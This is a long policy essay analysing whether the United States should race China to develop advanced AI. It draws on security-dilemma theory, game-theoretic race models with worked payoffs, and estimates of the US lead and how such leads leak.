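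In the spiral model, both sides are afraid and each exaggerates the other's hostility. If one government makes threats or builds up its military, its frightened rival responds in kind, so reassurance would work better. In the deterrence model, one side really is expansionist. If the other side makes concessions, the aggressor takes them as a sign of weakness, whereas firmness might stop it.

Europe had disastrous examples of both in the 20th century. The mutual fear of 1914 fits the spiral model fairly well. Two decades later, many in Britain believed skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, and they were predisposed to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis wrote that their policy would have suited a Germany content with its position, but that it "helped destroy Europe". Understanding the security dilemma can itself lead a government to mistake an ambitious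 rival for a frightened one.

The two models imply opposite AI policies for Washington. If Chinese leaders are mostly afraid of American power, faster American development gives them a reason to speed up, and credible restraint might slow them down. If they are mostly seeking dominance, American restraint could give them more time. Heavy Chinese investment in AI and a Chinese refusal to pause would each fit either model. Distinguishing between the models requires evidence of what China would do if it felt safe, which Bessent's prediction that "the Chinese won't pause" does not provide.

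A rival can also be both ambitious and afraid. Historians have long argued over whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to protect its existing position. Jervis thought the question partly misleading, because leaders who believe that attacking gives an advantage can see war as the best way to do both. If leaders come to believe that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate, ambitious and fearful countries will again have reason to act the same way, which will make their intentions even harder to infer from their behaviour.

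Spirals can also develop without any misunderstanding. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, treats the security dilemma as the rational basis of the spiral model, since states that want only security may have sound reasons to compete. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call such spirals "tragic" and distinguish them from spirals caused by misperception. The difference matters for the talks described in the previous section, because better communication can correct a false belief about China but will not help much if each government understands the other perfectly and still has reason to worry. They would then have to change the situation itself, for example through inspections or by making themselves harder to hurt. Repairing weak networks also makes sense under both models, because it frustrates an aggressor without frightening anyone else.

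### Is this an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, objects to calling this competition an arms race. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which two rivals are in an arms race only if their rivalry makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Defence budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by as much as 25.

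Scharre cites an estimate that the US Defense Department spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, roughly 0.7 per cent of its budget. Doubling that would have added less than one percentage point to the growth of defence spending. The current figure is presumably higher. Scharre also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that private companies do most of the investing, mainly in things that are not weapons.

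Scharre's objection does not extend to the security dilemma, which he considers the more accurate description because it requires only that one state's precautions make another less secure. That can happen even while military budgets stay flat. He gives the example of armies that automate more decisions for fear of reacting too slowly. They may gain no advantage over each other, and may end up with wars that commanders cannot easily control or stop.

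Competition can also shorten testing. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem because they were under pressure to stay on schedule. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. That pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival. AI companies already face similar pressure from commercial competitors, and rivalry with China could add to it.

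Those commercial competitors are also a reason to apply the theory cautiously. Wallace's definition excludes spending with domestic causes, and much of the haste in AI may have such causes. OpenAI would want to stay ahead of Anthropic even if China had no AI industry. To the extent that domestic competition drives American labs, reassurance from Beijing would not slow them, and the security dilemma explains less of their speed than politicians suggest.

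### What follows for the speed argument

The theory supports the speed argument in one of the four worlds, where attack has the advantage and nobody can read anyone's intentions. A peaceful state there may have to arm quickly. Scharre also reports Glaser's view that arming can be rational even when a rival will respond, since making an opponent less secure may deter it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps goes further. She argues that the main danger lies in a long period before AGI when states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race could make relations more stable. Her argument depends heavily on transparency, but a rival racing for an advantage has little reason to reveal how close it is. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

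None of this shows that speed makes a country safe. A state in the doubly dangerous world may choose its best available policy and still be in great danger, because its rival is doing the same. Jervis also described the belief that military strength is the only route to security, which is very close to premise 4. He thought governments that hold this belief will neglect other policies, such as addressing a rival's legitimate grievances, without finding out whether they would work.

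How much a country has to fear from falling behind depends partly on how vulnerable it is. When American officials debated building the hydrogen bomb, supporters of a crash programme warned that if the Soviet Union got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Jervis argues that fragile states have to act on the first ambiguous sign because, unlike resilient ones, they can't wait to see what others do. A country can therefore reduce the pressure to race by becoming less fragile.

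Jervis's account leaves out loss of control, because the states he describes assume that they will control their own weapons. Rendall and colleagues list loss of control as a separate risk of an AI race, alongside the older risks of being overtaken and starting a war. Because of this risk, speeding up can make a country less safe even before its rival responds.

Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building. Jervis thought the analysis was strongly biased because it left out the case in which neither side built. The speed argument has the same gap whenever it compares winning the race only with losing it.

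## When is racing the best reply to a rival that races?

When Bessent says that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", he is claiming that racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like this, where the best action can depend on what others do. A game has players, actions each player can take, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. If two countries can each race or hold back, the game has four outcomes. The British railway memorandum left out the one in which neither side builds.

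### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

An action is a dominant strategy if it is a player's best choice whatever the other player does. A pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing its own action alone. Both players can still be worse off in an equilibrium than they would be with a different pair of actions.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then revise the payoffs to turn it into a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. The table shows one country's payoffs in both games, and the rival's payoffs mirror them. The two authors attach little weight to the numbers beyond their order.

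| The country's choice | Prisoner's dilemma, rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma, rival races | Trust dilemma, rival holds back | Trust dilemma, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A country's best reply to each choice by its rival is the option with the higher number in that column. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is dominant because it scores higher whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. In the trust dilemma, the best reply is to do whatever the rival does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Which one the countries end up in depends on what each expects of the other.

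Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change three payoffs to get from one game to the other. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because they think a race would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate other countries, which could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, would reduce the dangers further.

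A country is in a prisoner's dilemma if it prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, and in a trust dilemma if it prefers mutual restraint. Making mutual racing worse doesn't change either country's best choice, as long as each still prefers it to holding back while the other races. So a person can believe that an AI race would be terrible for everyone and still consistently conclude that each country should race.

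That stops being true if mutual racing is worse for a country than holding back alone. The country should then hold back even if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set this possibility aside in a footnote, where they note that human extinction may be much worse than an adversary's dominance.

Their last change is the most questionable for a world without an agreement. After the first two, holding back and racing are equally good against a restrained rival, and racing is still better against a racing one. A country would therefore lose nothing by racing. The trust dilemma appears only when they add two points to the payoff of mutual restraint for cooperation and deterrence. Advocates of speed assume there is no such cooperation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that avoiding a race without it may be hard.

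They also take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that certainty unrealistic because they think a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. This may well be right, but a payoff table cannot establish how Beijing or Washington would behave.

### Cutting corners by degrees

A country can choose a level of caution between full and none. Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, and so can greater enmity between them, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the danger also grows as the teams learn more about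 each other.

In that model, the team with the best performance always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Each state starts with some research capability, and whatever it invests in safety reduces its performance. Decisiveness measures how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. If decisiveness is low, the outcome depends mostly on luck, so a state gains little by investing less in safety. If it is high, a state that is slightly less careful than its rival can expect to win. Both states then have reason to be less careful, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

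States that discover their capabilities are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close drastically reduce safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race in which everyone knows everyone's capabilities is less risky than one in which each state knows only its own, except when decisiveness is high. This conditionally supports Sarah Kreps's view that a more transparent race could be more stable. Openness between the United States and China would help if one were well ahead or if a small lead were worth little, but it could do harm if they were close and both believed that a lead of a few months would decide the race.

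The Manhattan Project went ahead partly because the American government did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Hostility matters as well. In the simplest version of the model, in which states don't know their own capability, doubling their enmity halves the level of safety they choose, unless safety was at its maximum to begin with. Emery-Xu and colleagues also set the payoff from a disaster at zero, the same as a state gets for losing to its worst possible enemy. No government in their model can therefore consider losing control of AI worse than total defeat, although many opponents of racing do.

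### How much trust does restraint need?

Katzke and Futerman derive a trust dilemma from two assumptions that advocates of racing also make, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, an American project would give China a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. A state that mainly wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

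They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. Their table, read in the way that fits their argument, gives a country 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is above one-ninth, so a country that thought its rival about 12 per cent likely to hold back should hold back too. The same calculation for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's trust dilemma gives one-third, so that game requires three times as much trust, although its payoffs are in the same order.

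This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspection under an agreement could work even if it were far from perfect. But they also give an example in which a government would choose to race. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, because it prefers a 10 per cent chance of ruin to a 20 per cent one. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would not build the system.

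The required confidence goes from one-ninth to nine-tenths because the example leaves out the risks of war and of a seizure of power at home, which Katzke and Futerman count elsewhere. An American official who takes only loss of control seriously, and puts its probability at 10 per cent, could reject their conclusion without making a logical error.

### When the damage is done either way

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, derives the boundary between the two games from a few quantities. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*, from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance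 of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below a half, to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average by accelerating, before counting the danger. If that gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

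Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80, or 16. With a shared cost of 10, a country gets 60 from mutual restraint and 66 from accelerating alone, so restraint is not stable. With a shared cost of 30, accelerating alone brings only 46, so each country will keep to the baseline if it expects the other to.

The result is different if the rival is already accelerating, because the country then gets 60 − *c* by accelerating too and 44 − *c* by holding back. Accelerating is better by 16 however large *c* is, even if *c* stands for the end of civilisation. Abraham and colleagues say that in all the games they analyse, a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will. This is the speed argument in mathematical form, from a respected and fairly neutral source.

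This result depends on a single assumption, however, that one reckless country creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing. In the model, the full harm falls on both countries even if the careful one gets to AGI first. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. Suppose instead that a second racing country adds further harm, *d*. Racing against a racing rival is then the better reply only if *d* is less than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 16 in the example. A country facing a racing rival therefore has to compare what it would gain by racing with the danger its own racing would add, since the danger the rival has already created is the same either way.

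Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, since countries can revise their plans. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary progress. If they have to commit to one pace from the start, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < the extra return per round from mutual restraint.

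Here *p* is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and the extra return is what a country earns per round under mutual restraint minus what it would earn by accelerating alone. With a gain of 16 and a cost of 10, the remaining temptation is 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country has to earn about 0.7 more per round under mutual restraint than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 6 more. Even the smaller margin may be hard to reach, because a country that accelerates alone would presumably win customers from its rival.

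The condition is easier to meet if countries can react to each other. Under a grim trigger, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. This can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely enough in any one round and two restrained countries do better per round than two accelerating ones. But each country has to be able to see what the other is doing, and the threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer, because there may be no later rounds. An understanding between Washington and Beijing would therefore be easier to keep if they reached it early.

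### How bad would losing control have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful about restraint. It argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, and that in some conditions a state should pause even if its rival does not. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Members of the institute also commented on drafts. A third author, Leonard Dung, also worked on *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent. These ties are a good reason to check the argument, which readers can do using the formulas in the appendix.

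Two states each either race or pause. The winner of the race builds superintelligence, and only the winner's level of safety, *s*, determines whether it stays under control. A pausing state has *s* = 1 and never loses control. A racing state has *s* = 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe costs both states *C*. A state's expected payoff is

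chance of winning × [*s*(own) − (1 − *s*(own))*C*] + chance of losing × [*s*(rival)(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*(rival))*C*].

If both states make the same choice, the more capable one wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where exp stands for the exponential function. Δ is its lead in capability, and σ measures how far luck can overturn a lead. Racing against a pausing rival adds 1 − *s* to a state's effective capability, which improves its odds of winning by a factor of exp(*B*), with *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

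When *W* = 1, losing the race is worth nothing. Losing control is then as bad as losing to the rival if *C* = 0. If *C* = 1, losing control is worse than losing to the rival by the same amount that winning is better.

The numbers that follow come from putting values into the paper's formulas, because the paper shows its results as curves. The table gives the expected payoff for one of two equally capable rival states at three values of *C*, with *W* = 1, *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.2.

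| Outcome for the state | *C* = 0.5 | *C* = 1.5 | *C* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

At 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both states race. At 1.5, it is a trust dilemma. At 2.5, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

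The boundaries between these games are at *C* values of about 0.76 and 2.16, and both come from weighing a better chance of winning against the risk of disaster. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of a safe win from 50 to about 57.7 per cent, a gain of 7.7 points, but creates a 10.2 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing is then worthwhile only if *C* is below 7.7/10.2, or about 0.76.

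If the rival is racing, a state that pauses as well as it can lowers its own chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 32.1 per cent. It also lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 to 10.2 per cent, because a careful state wins about a third of the time. Giving up 10.4 points of its chance of a safe win to remove 4.8 points of catastrophe risk is worthwhile if *C* is above about 2.16. Between the two boundaries, a state should pause only if it trusts its rival to do the same.

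The general conditions are short enough to write out. With *P* now standing for a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should join a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1,

and it should pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Both thresholds fall as a state's own chance of winning rises, so a leader has more room for caution than a laggard. For example, a state with a lead of Δ = 0.2 has a 73 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice, so its thresholds are lower than its rival's.

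| State | Joins a pausing rival from | Pauses against a racing rival from |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | *C* ≈ 0.76 | *C* ≈ 2.16 |
| Leader | any *C* | *C* ≈ 0.70 |
| Laggard | *C* ≈ 1.57 | *C* ≈ 3.63 |

If *C* is below 0.70, both states race. From 0.70 to 1.57, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Above 1.57, both pause. The laggard would pause against a racing leader only if *C* were at least 3.63, but a sensible leader would pause at much lower values. Once the leader has reason to pause whatever the laggard does, the laggard can expect it to pause, so with a lead of this size there is no range of *C* in which restraint needs trust.

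The leader can pause and still win 56 per cent of the time, because its lead of 0.2 is larger than the 0.15 that the laggard gains by cutting corners. A comfortable lead is therefore a reason to be careful rather than to hurry, contrary to a common version of the speed argument. This fits Aschenbrenner's idea of building up a lead in order to use it for safety. The danger is a laggard that is highly hostile and fairly close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, uses a different model and finds that such a laggard is willing to cut corners for a chance of winning, while one that is far behind or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

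### Testing the model

The word "pause" is misleading here, because it means something closer to careful development than to a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues describe it as a temporary halt, but in the formulas a pausing state is still in the race and can win it. When both states pause, one of them builds safe superintelligence, which is why each gets 0.5.

The result depends on whether a state that pauses can still win. If it stops and has no chance of winning, the racing rival wins for certain and the 15 per cent risk remains. With *W* = 1 and equal rivals, the pausing state then gets −0.15*C*, whereas it would get 0.425 − 0.15*C* by racing. Racing is better by 0.425 at every value of *C*, just as in the RAND model. The case for pausing alone therefore supports slowing down to be safer while staying in contention, but not stopping unilaterally.

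Another weakness is the assumption that only the winner's caution affects the risk, so if the careful state wins, the game ends and everyone is safe. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a reckless rival might go on to build its own system after losing and could still cause the catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's conduct matters more relative to the winner's. The RAND model is at the opposite extreme, with full damage whoever wins. The truth probably lies in between and depends on whether the first superintelligence would enable its owner to stop others from building their own.

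The safety level of 0.85 also sets both the danger of racing, at 15 per cent, and the speed gained, at 0.15, although nothing in the real world ties these two numbers together. The thresholds are sensitive to how much that speed is worth. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, another case in the paper, luck matters less and racing improves the odds more. For equal rivals, the thresholds then rise from 0.76 and 2.16 to about 1.59 and 8.86, so a government would have to consider loss of control far worse than defeat before it paused against a racing rival. Lowering *W* to 0.7, with σ back at 0.2, lowers the thresholds to about 0.23 and 1.22.

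Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. The formulas don't quite support that reading, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds superintelligence. A high σ makes the winner harder to predict, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that both countries spend fortunes and neither succeeds.

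The game is also played only once, so neither state can watch the other and adjust. If the game unfolded over time, Roussel and colleagues expect that a state would pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival. This doesn't settle how long a rational pause would last, and the pause might end just when the technology became most dangerous.

Above all, the model assumes that *C* is an objective number that is the same for both countries. In practice, leaders would act on their own beliefs about it, which may differ. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes as evidence that the perceived cost is rising. Most of the government action on their list dates from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. Polls and letters may influence leaders, but Trump and Bessent have since rejected a pause, which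 suggests that their *C* is low or that they think racing is safer than the model assumes.

### Which payoffs are real?

In the models, racing is not always the best reply to a rival that races, because the best reply depends on the payoffs. A country does best to race if the rival's recklessness creates all the danger by itself, or if losing control of AI would be little worse than losing the race. But it does better not to race if its own haste would add enough danger to outweigh the better chance of winning.

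Mathematics alone can't settle which of these describes the United States and China. That depends on how likely racing is to end in loss of control, how much a lead is worth, how large the American lead is, and how people compare two disasters that have never happened. The last of these is partly a moral judgement. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind by setting fire to the atmosphere with the first atomic test, so his *C* was very high. Someone who thinks a world under Chinese domination would be about as bad as extinction has a *C* close to zero, and can rationally choose to race.

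A pact can also change the payoffs. *The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Stafford and Trager, models one in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing, because each side does better by keeping it. Changing the payoffs matters most in a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance alone achieves nothing. In a trust dilemma, it may be enough for each side to show that it is holding back.

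Officials' reasons for racing imply different games. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would gain by racing even if China stopped, so China's behaviour would be irrelevant to the American decision. Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" fits that game, but Bessent's "because the Chinese won't pause" makes the decision depend on China. If China's refusal is really the reason, the United States would be willing to pause if China did, and the two countries are in a trust dilemma. Washington would then have a strong interest in finding out whether China would hold back if it could rely on the United States to do the same.

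## Does being ahead make a country safer?

The models in the previous section assume a value for winning. In practice, the value of a lead depends on what a country can do with it. Defenders might use it to fix weaknesses before anyone attacks. It might also deter an enemy from attacking, or stop a rival from gaining an irreversible advantage.

### What a lead can buy

The defensive argument is clearest in cybersecurity. A country with the best model can give it to the people who maintain its browsers, banks and power grids, so they can look for flaws that nobody else's model can find yet. Many attackers will rely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the best of these six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

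How much safety a lead provides depends on how fast organisations can fix flaws in their software. A six-month lead protects an organisation that can find a flaw, write a fix and install it within six months. That is long enough for a browser maker that needs one month, but not for a hospital that needs a year. Extending the lead to nine months would help only the organisations that need between six and nine. If the hospital learned to install updates within five months, the six-month lead would be enough to protect it.

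Even this calculation is too generous, because a published fix reveals the flaw. In a test Epoch AI reported on 29 October, the open model GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with such a model doesn't have to discover the flaw, so the defenders' better model doesn't protect users until they receive the update.

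A lead could also matter in a conventional war. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts most claims about AGI's military effects, but he accepts that the first state to have it might aim its conventional missiles much more accurately. If that state were China, he writes, it could use the advantage to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. An American lead might deter such an attack by making it less likely to succeed. Fearon guesses that once several states have AGI, it will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves.

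The most serious argument for speed is that falling behind might be permanent. If AI systems take over much of AI research, each generation could help build the next one faster. Suppose that capability doubles every *D* months, and that the leader is *L* months ahead of a rival on the same path. The leader's systems are then

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as capable as the rival's. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of six months, they are twice as capable. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead would make them 64 times as capable. Capability isn't really a quantity that doubles, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why people who expect an "intelligence explosion" care so much about a few months.

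The ratio shrinks towards one if progress slows, even if the lead in months stays the same. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an article for the website Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) treat self-improvement as the best case for a durable lead but doubt it will produce one. They point out that technologies usually show diminishing returns, and expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the bottlenecks. China may have the advantage in some of these. Nobody yet knows what the doubling time would be if AI did most of the research, so this argument for speed depends on a forecast.

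### Would a faster race be calmer?

Sarah Kreps makes a case for speed that doesn't depend on who wins. She compares the years before AGI to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI could make such crises less likely, because governments could use it to simulate how a rival might react to a blockade, or what sanctions would do to an economy. If rivals agreed on common methods for these simulations, they might misread each other less often.

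Her argument depends on openness, which would come from published test results and signs of how much computing others use. She admits that a state might gain by hiding its progress, so she proposes building up openness in small steps that others can check.

Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, but Miles Brundage, in the same volume, expects at least a "digital-only" version by the end of 2027 unless people make significant efforts to prevent it. If Brundage is right, the uncertain period will be short even without hurrying, so hurrying would gain little.

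Kreps's argument doesn't support staying ahead either. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first". The United States and China could meet that aim by reaching AGI together, with each able to see the other's work.

### How large is the American lead?

Researchers usually express a lead in months. One method is to take a new model from the follower and count the months since one of the leader's models first scored as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page, applies this method to an index of difficult tests. In its June data, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed American model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model in June scored 60. The 3.4 months measure how long it took to match an older result, and GLM-5.2 was further than that behind the frontier.

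This method also measures the gap just after the follower releases a model, when the gap is smallest. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months and is four months behind at each release. Just before the next release, its best available model is eight months behind, so the average gap is six months.

The main estimates use different tests and compare different groups of models. Epoch AI (2026) combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI had published an earlier estimate on the same index. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI, 2025) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi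 K3, on cyber tasks, including writing programs that exploit flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models against the frontier | 3 months behind on average, about 7 index points |
| CAISI, November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking against leading American models | Best Chinese model at its release, but still behind |
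| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the frontier | About 8 months behind |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models against the best closed ones | 4 months behind on average, 8 index points |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 against the newest models with strong cyber skills | Significantly weaker in preliminary tests |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open model against closed ones, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months behind |

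The difference between four months and eight may come partly from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. It suggests that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests show. Doubling Epoch's four months would give roughly CAISI's figure, though that may be a coincidence. The analysis also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

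The gap between open and closed models is also only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. Many leading open models are Chinese, but laboratories in both countries may have stronger systems they have not released. The American lead in 2026 seems to be between four and eight months, and is probably nearer eight for cyber capabilities. DW (2026), the German broadcaster, reports that China was once up to five years behind. Most of that lead has gone, but on Epoch's index the gap did not shrink further between late 2025 and the spring of 2026.

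### How leads leak

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that no lead in AI will last long enough to justify giving up safety rules for it. He points to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one there fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

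These figures exaggerate the convergence. When two models both approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one of them would do much better on harder questions. CAISI's estimate, made more than a year after Abiri's data end, still puts the lead at eight months. That fits his narrower claim that leads in AI last months, not decades.

Arbel and Tokson describe several ways in which a lead leaks:

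- **Published research.** Google published the design behind today's language models, the transformer, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.
- **Open release.** DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's open Llama models. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well.
- **Distillation.** A company can train its own model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
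- **Theft.** Arbel and Tokson judge that American AI companies often couldn't keep out a sophisticated state attacker. Abiri cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its work.

Rivals also learn from a leader's success that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

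A company that copies another's outputs or follows its published ideas will usually stay somewhat behind, because it has to wait for something to copy. But a state that steals a finished model's weights could almost catch up overnight, however large the lead. Working faster does not prevent theft, and may make it easier if labs neglect security to save time.

If a rival always catches up within six months, doubling the leader's pace brings both countries to dangerous capabilities sooner and leaves the lead at six months. Arbel and Tokson similarly say that faster American development brings forward comparable Chinese systems, and vice versa.

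But leakage also makes falling behind less frightening. If an American lead can't last, a Chinese one may not last either, and American companies could copy from China. An advocate of speed might reply that a Chinese government with a clear lead would stop its companies from releasing their models, whereas American labs would still publish. That is possible, but a ban on releases would not stop distillation or spying.

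Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on expensive factories and on skills that people learn by practice. An AI lead could last longer if it came mainly from access to chips rather than from ideas, which is part of the reasoning behind export controls.

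### Could a lead become decisive?

A lead in AI would give the United States or China a decisive strategic advantage only if that country could overcome its nuclear-armed rival. Fearon sees two ways AGI could make this possible, though he thinks both are unlikely. The country with AGI could destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them, or stop almost every weapon the rival launched.

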